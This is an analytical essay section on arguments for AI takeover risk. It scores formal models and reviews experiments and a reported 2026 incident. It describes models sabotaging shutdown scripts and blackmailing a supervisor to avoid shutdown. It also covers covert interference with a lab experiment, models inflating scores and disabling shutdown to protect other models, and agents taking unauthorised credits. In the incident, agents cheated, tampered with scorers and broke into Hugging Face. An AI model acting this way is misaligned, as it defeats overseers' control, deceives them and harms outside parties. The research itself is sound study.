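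Each of the other conditions makes a model harder to solve. A world of only 100 objects, each either intact or dismantled, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, before anyone adds humans who can negotiate or an agent that can copy itself. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a model might have to be too complex to analyse rigorously, in which case current scientific methods could fail to detect a real danger. They don't prove this, and a problem with many states may still be solvable if the world has a simple structure. They also suggest dividing the question into parts that researchers could study separately.

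We can apply Kovarik and colleagues' conditions to three models from earlier sections: the four-state shutdown example based on Turner and colleagues, Thompson's monopolist that taxes people, and Mohseni's basic bargaining model. Kovarik and colleagues don't score any of the earlier models themselves.

| Condition | Shutdown example | Taxing monopolist | Bargaining model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC0, attempt at accuracy | No | Arguably | Arguably |
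| NC1, no ready-made human values | No | No | No |
| NC2, world can come apart | No | Partly | Partly |
| NC3, extinction is possible | No | No | Partly |
| NC4, ways round restrictions | No | No | No |
| FS, formally solvable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these scores are debatable. Thompson and Mohseni both try to represent how humans and a powerful AI might deal with each other, although their numbers are assumptions. In both models the agent can take everything humans have, but it can't change the rules of the game. Thompson's humans keep producing a little after losing everything, so they never die out. In Mohseni's model, a human share of zero could stand for extinction, though the model has no variable for population. All three models fail NC1 because shutdown is a single state, taxing and taking everything are labelled options, and human welfare depends only on a share of resources.

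These low scores show that the models can't settle whether extreme optimisation would cause extinction, which they weren't built to do. The conditions come from one particular argument, and finding the conditions for a model of subjugation requires an argument about subjugation, such as the one above. A model that tests P2 must let humans resist and sometimes win. Saklakov's basic model can't test P2 because it assumes that every takeover succeeds. A model that tests P3 must give the agent an alternative to ruling that might be better, and Saklakov's does this by letting the agent keep complying. Thompson's model starts with a monopolist that has already won, so it can help show how a ruler would treat people but not whether an AI would become one.

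### Can anything count against these arguments?

Andreessen also complained that arguments for existential risk from AI make no testable predictions, and so are closer to religion than to science. Koçak and colleagues identify this as one of two sources of his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

The complaint is hardest to answer when someone interprets every observation as a sign of danger. If an AI misbehaves, they say it is misaligned, and if it behaves well, they say it is hiding its intentions. Suppose they put the chance that it secretly wants power at 20%. If the AI has a 90% chance of behaving well for a year whether or not it wants power, a year of good behaviour is not evidence either way, and their estimate should stay at 20%, not rise.

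Waiting for the predicted date might not help much either, because a catastrophe may leave nobody to learn from it and a safe outcome may be only weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and another gives 0.1%. If 2070 arrives safely, the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so it favours the second forecast by a factor of only 1.11. A prediction with no date is even harder to test, because a believer can always say that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet.

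Anyone who counts bad behaviour as evidence that an AI is dangerous has to count good behaviour as at least slight evidence that it isn't. Suppose an AI that wants power would behave well 60% of the time, because it sometimes gives itself away, and a harmless one would behave well 95% of the time. If we initially think there is a 20% chance that an AI wants power, good behaviour should lower our estimate to about 14%, and bad behaviour should raise it to about 67%.

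People can test an argument's premises even when they can't safely test its conclusion. Bob can find out whether the Moon moves without launching the rocket. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, Yudkowsky's argument includes the claims that developers train AI on internet-connected computers and that a system able to find security flaws could use them to get out. The first is documented, and researchers can test the second on an isolated network. They can't safely test his further claim that an escaped AI could improve itself until it was able to kill everyone. Similarly, in the argument about ruling, experiments on existing systems can provide evidence about what an AI prefers, but not about whether a much stronger one would succeed.

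A premise is testable only if its defenders accept that something could count against it. Sceptics can break this rule too. Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim that AI could threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, such as recklessness or poor foresight. They imagine researchers who each act sensibly but whose separate discoveries are dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is also a frailty. By that standard, any harm from any technology is due to human frailty, so the claim is trivially true and doesn't help identify which frailties to address.

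Applying the results to stronger systems requires the further premise that those systems would behave the same way. An AI that accepts shutdown in 1,000 trials, for example, might do so only because it has no chance of resisting. Researchers could check this by giving increasingly capable systems realistic opportunities to resist in a sealed environment, and by stating beforehand which results would change their minds. However, they couldn't safely test a system able to overpower humanity.

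## Comparing the premises with observed behaviour

Many premises in these models concern what agents prefer and how they respond to orders, obstacles and rewards. Researchers can now observe some of this directly. Most of the evidence comes from language models working as agents, meaning they can run commands, edit files and use other software.

### Do agents avoid shutdown?

The best-known shutdown experiment comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script to switch the model off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which it could do by sabotaging the script.

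OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argue in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that these results, which seem to support instrumental convergence, can be explained more simply by conflicting instructions. They read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. It often treated the shutdown warning as part of the puzzle, as someone in an escape room might if a voice announced that taking the key would end the game.

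Resistance to shutdown disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini once the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown took priority. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, it also disappeared when the prompt explained that the developers would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had a strong desire to survive, that explanation should have increased their resistance.

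In the discussion of the article, one critic replied that a clear order might outweigh a model's reason to stay switched on without removing that reason. Developers can't write an order against every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the experimenters answered that staying on to finish an assigned task differs from wanting to stay on in general, and that the maths test was evidence only of the former. If people can set an agent's goal in plain language, they may also be able to set limits that override it. The critic thought the distinction mattered less, because agents given a new goal in every conversation would still arrive at the same intermediate goals each time.

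Both motives predict resistance in the original test, so the test can't distinguish between them. But the models' obedience to clear orders suggests that any general wish to stay on was weak. They resembled Carlsmith's employee when her inhibitions are stronger than her ambition.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of work. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents doing programming tasks and observed what a model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of software problems, 3.6% of those on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% of those based on real developers' conversations.

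They also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a fake shutdown order in a file or query result the model was reading. The table covers the command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Obeyed a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
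| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some apparent resistance is reasonable caution, because an outsider could easily sabotage an agent that obeyed every instruction to stop, whatever its source.

Caution can't explain every case. In the tests based on developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. When models gave a reason, the reason was often that the task came first or was nearly finished. Some treated a warning that the budget was nearly exhausted as a reason to hurry. Biyani and colleagues don't list a wish to survive among the common reasons.

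### Blackmail and loyalty to other models

The results of Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" are harder to explain by conflicting instructions. In its best-known scenario, a model reads fictional company emails and learns that a supervisor plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. Anthropic's own model, Claude 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Models from other companies also used blackmail.

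Most of the models still resorted to blackmail when the prompt gave them no explicit goal and the emails said that their replacement would have the same priorities. A model pursuing only those priorities would have had little reason to object. Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others distrusted the claims about the replacement or asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a forum post, applies the unclear-instructions explanation to this study too, but acknowledges that blackmail continued when the prompt contained explicit safety warnings.

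Another explanation is that the scenario was staged, with a threat, a secret and a deadline all at once, which a model might have treated as cues in a story. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small 48-run replication of two of Anthropic's scenarios, in which newer models refused or hedged. Training may have made models better behaved, or they may recognise scenarios that have been public for a year.

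*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the old blackmail tests, but describes new failures. In one scenario, set in a fictional AI laboratory, the agent had objected to an experiment that would change how a model described its own inner states. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Many of the other eleven models interfered openly, but only one did so secretly, in one run. The agent's objection was ethical, so the case suggests that an agent may resist human control for reasons that have little to do with gaining power. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

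Models may also protect each other. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave seven models jobs at a fictional company. Doing the work faithfully would lead to another model being shut down. All seven sometimes protected the other model, for example by inflating its performance scores. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model before. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do its job.

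Instrumental convergence doesn't easily explain why a model would save another model, because doing so didn't help with the assigned work. The researchers suggest role-play, patterns in training data, an overly broad idea of harm, or a genuine preference for preserving models as possible causes. Whatever the cause, the behaviour matters for Mohseni's account of selection, in which misaligned AI can spread if AI monitors fail to report it.

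### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tried to avoid both unclear orders and melodrama by giving ten models seven routine computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one job, a cloud service is about to run out of credits. The official procedure is to reduce the service's usage and request an extension, but the agent could instead take another team's credits without approval.

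Each job had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The rules permitted it in 18 of those 86, so the rate of disobedience was lower than 5.1%.

| Change to the job | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after |
|---|---|---|
| Block the official procedure | 4 of 210 | 37 of 210 |
| Make the rules vague | 4 of 210 | 14 of 210 |
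| Say that success is critical | 4 of 210 | 4 of 210 |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless | 17 of 210 | 1 of 210 |

Agents took shortcuts mainly when these helped them finish the job, as an instrumental explanation predicts. In 74 of the 83 cases where the records clearly showed that an agent took a shortcut for the task, it had tried the official procedure first. When the official procedure was blocked, one model, GLM-5.1, took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

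Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. If the runs are independent, a model with no cases in 168 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 1.8%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users. The jobs were also short, so the experiment couldn't reveal much about plans that take months.

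### Do agents respond to incentives and cooperate?

The games in earlier sections assume that agents choose whatever gives them the best payoff. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presented 15 models with 1,535 high-stakes stories, each built around a simple game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. This is another prisoner's dilemma, with accepting limits as the cooperative choice.

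In 39% of cases, the models failed to choose the action that was best for both sides combined. In prisoner's dilemmas, they chose it 47% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between models. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% of these games, DeepSeek V3.2 in 8% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. A modeller who assumed pure self-interest would predict Grok's choices well but Claude's badly.

Distrust, as well as self-interest, can prevent cooperation. In a stag hunt, each side does best by cooperating if the other side does too, so an agent that refuses may distrust its partner. The models cooperated in only 57% of these games. Changes to the rules improved outcomes by up to 31%, and mediation worked best. This gives some support to Salib and Goldstein's hope that institutions can make peace easier, at least for models like these.

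But the models were choosing for characters in a story, and their choices had no consequences for them. They may have chosen what they think a responsible minister should do, rather than what they would do to protect a goal of their own. The stories also involve two players in equal positions who each choose once, whereas subjugation involves unequal players and usually a long relationship.

### Do they have stable preferences?

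To predict what an agent will do from its preferences, a modeller needs those preferences to stay the same across situations. Cobben and colleagues ran part of their test five times. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59% of prisoner's dilemmas, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between runs. Tossing a weighted coin for each of the 50 stories would produce about as much variation. DeepSeek V3.2 was much steadier in Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to back down. It chose the best joint action 87% of the time, and this varied by only 1 point between runs, compared with about 5 for a weighted coin.

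A model that repeats the same choice in the same story has passed only an easy test of stability. Cobben and colleagues found that the order and framing of the prompt influenced the models' failures, and changing the setting can have a much larger effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts in 17% of the runs by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, and interfered in 19 of 20 runs in the fictional laboratory. When Biyani and colleagues sent it shutdown requests that it could verify, it failed to comply in about 1% of tests or fewer. A model with a strong, general desire to keep running would have failed to comply more often.

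The model might still have a stable preference that nobody has described correctly, such as wanting to finish its work unless its operator clearly tells it to stop. It might also behave differently when it suspects a test. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that the laboratory scenario might be an evaluation. It was only slightly more likely to interfere secretly in those runs, but there were too few runs to tell whether its suspicion made a difference.

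There is even less evidence that current models have long-range goals of their own. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests models for covert misbehaviour. Every model tested schemed in about three-quarters of runs or more once the prompt gave it an explicit long-term goal, which suggests that models seldom supply such a goal themselves.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings that about 1,200 agents, each running in its own closed environment, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack.

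It started when one agent concluded that it couldn't complete its task legitimately. Within hours, the agents had a general method of cheating. They then spent days trying to make their results look legitimate, because they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would otherwise reject them. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or login details and computing infrastructure that the group could share.

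The agents pursued access and resources that nobody had given them, as instrumental convergence predicts. They also caused real harm to an outside company, and no experimenter had written a scenario to provoke this. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that agents will overreach when it helps with a task than the blackmail scenarios are.

The observed behaviour is much weaker evidence of long-range power-seeking. The agents' stated reasons mostly concerned the test, and they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a desire for self-preservation.

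These sacrifices are also evidence against the idea that each agent was only trying to pass its own test. The agents behaved more like Carlsmith's copies that share a goal. They may have come to see the group's success as part of their task, or been imitating a loyal team. In either case, relying on copies to be too selfish to cooperate would be unwise.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, almost always complied with verifiable shutdown requests in Biyani and colleagues' tests. An agent can therefore obey an order to stop and still go too far when nobody gives one. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that the investigators called "highly persistent", so the incident may not be typical of other agents. One agent decided that the attack was malicious and refused to take part, according to the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation*.

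The investigators inferred motives partly from the agents' written reasoning, which may not show why they acted. Their data came almost entirely from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. If agents kept their access after it stopped helping with the test, that would suggest a broader interest in power. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them.

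An agent doesn't need a long-range plan to be dangerous. If developers give it a task that takes years, overreaching to complete it could look much like pursuing power.

### Do agents still need people?

Agents currently depend on people to mine the raw materials for computers, make the chips, build the data centres and maintain the power grid. But none of the experiments above measures Mohseni's θ, the share of an agent's full output that it could produce without humans.

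Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite tests in which models, when prompted or given suitable tools, could copy their own weights and acquire computing power. An agent that did this outside a test would depend less on its developer, but its copies would still run on machines that people built and powered. Lynch and colleagues mention an AI agent that runs a profitable shop in an office. That shows some ability to replace a manager, but not to replace everyone who makes and delivers the goods.

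The share of jobs that machines can do is also a poor measure of θ. If machines can do 19 of a supply chain's 20 essential steps, the agent could still produce nothing alone once its stocks ran out. But stocks might last a long time, so dependence on people restrains patient agents far more than impatient ones. Suppose an agent got rid of its human workers, then lost 10% of its computers each year and couldn't replace them. With a yearly discount factor of 0.5, its future output would still be worth 91% of what it would have been with humans. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would be worth only 9%.

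### What conquest and colonial rule can show

People who warn about AI takeover often compare it to conquest. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men, and Spain went on to rule millions of people. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and later collected taxes and commanded an army across much of India. These cases show that outnumbering a rival doesn't guarantee safety, and that trade can lead to political control.

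A list of successful conquests can't show how often small groups succeed, because it would look the same whether half of all attempts succeeded or one in a hundred did. It leaves out attempts that failed. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four members of his expedition eventually reached Mexico City. The Mapuche kept most of their land in southern Chile out of Spanish hands for centuries, and Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896.

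The small groups that conquered larger populations also had help. Pizarro arrived after disease and civil war had weakened the Inca Empire. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with many thousands of local allies, and most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indian. The small group often won by leading part of the larger population against the rest. If the analogy holds for AI, divisions among humans could matter as much as the AI's own strength.

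The conquerors weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered, so these cases offer little support for the premise that an AI smarter than humans could rule them. Human control over other animals is a closer comparison because humans are more intelligent than they are, but no other animal designed humans, inspected their reasoning or could switch them off.

Several other premises don't apply to AI. Conquerors wanted land, wealth and status, but people mainly disagree about what an AI would want. The Incas couldn't reach Spain to cut off Pizarro's supplies, whereas humans control the land that data centres stand on. Other differences favour the AI. For example, Spanish conquerors fought one another, and rivals killed Pizarro in 1541, while copies of an AI might cooperate much better.

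How conquerors treated people depended on what they wanted from them. In the Andes, Spain needed miners and forced people to work. In much of Australia, British settlers wanted land more than labour and drove Aboriginal people off it. This roughly matches Thompson's model, which predicts subjugation when people are worth more than the resources they use and expulsion when they are worth less. But two cases that happen to fit the model are no more representative than a list of famous conquests.

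### The evidence for each premise

| Premise | Evidence for | Evidence against | What would change the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents avoid shutdown | Three models resisted in 88–95% of runs of the maths test, and some newer ones continue after verifying an order | Clear orders removed most resistance, and newer models failed to comply in under 4% of verifiable tests | Resistance to a clear, verified order when there is no task left to finish |
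| Agents overreach when it helps with a task | They took more shortcuts when the official procedure was blocked, and hundreds joined the Hugging Face attack | Shortcuts were rare in ordinary conditions, and some models took none | Rates of overreach on tasks that last months |
| Agents act as self-interested players | Some models cooperated in under 10% of prisoner's dilemmas | Others cooperated in up to 98% | Games whose results affect the agent's own task |
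| Agents have stable preferences | Some models made similar choices when researchers repeated a test | Behaviour changed greatly between settings | A description of an agent's preferences that predicts its behaviour in new settings |
| Agents seek power over the long term | The July agents coordinated for days and gained access without permission | Their reasons mostly concerned the test | Agents that keep or expand their access after their task ends |
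| Agents need human labour | People still make and maintain the hardware | Agents can copy themselves and do some managers' work | A supply chain for computing that runs without people |
| A small, capable group can overcome a large one | Some conquests succeeded against enormous odds | Many attempts failed, and successful conquerors often had local allies | A count of all attempts, and contests between AI and human defenders in sealed environments |
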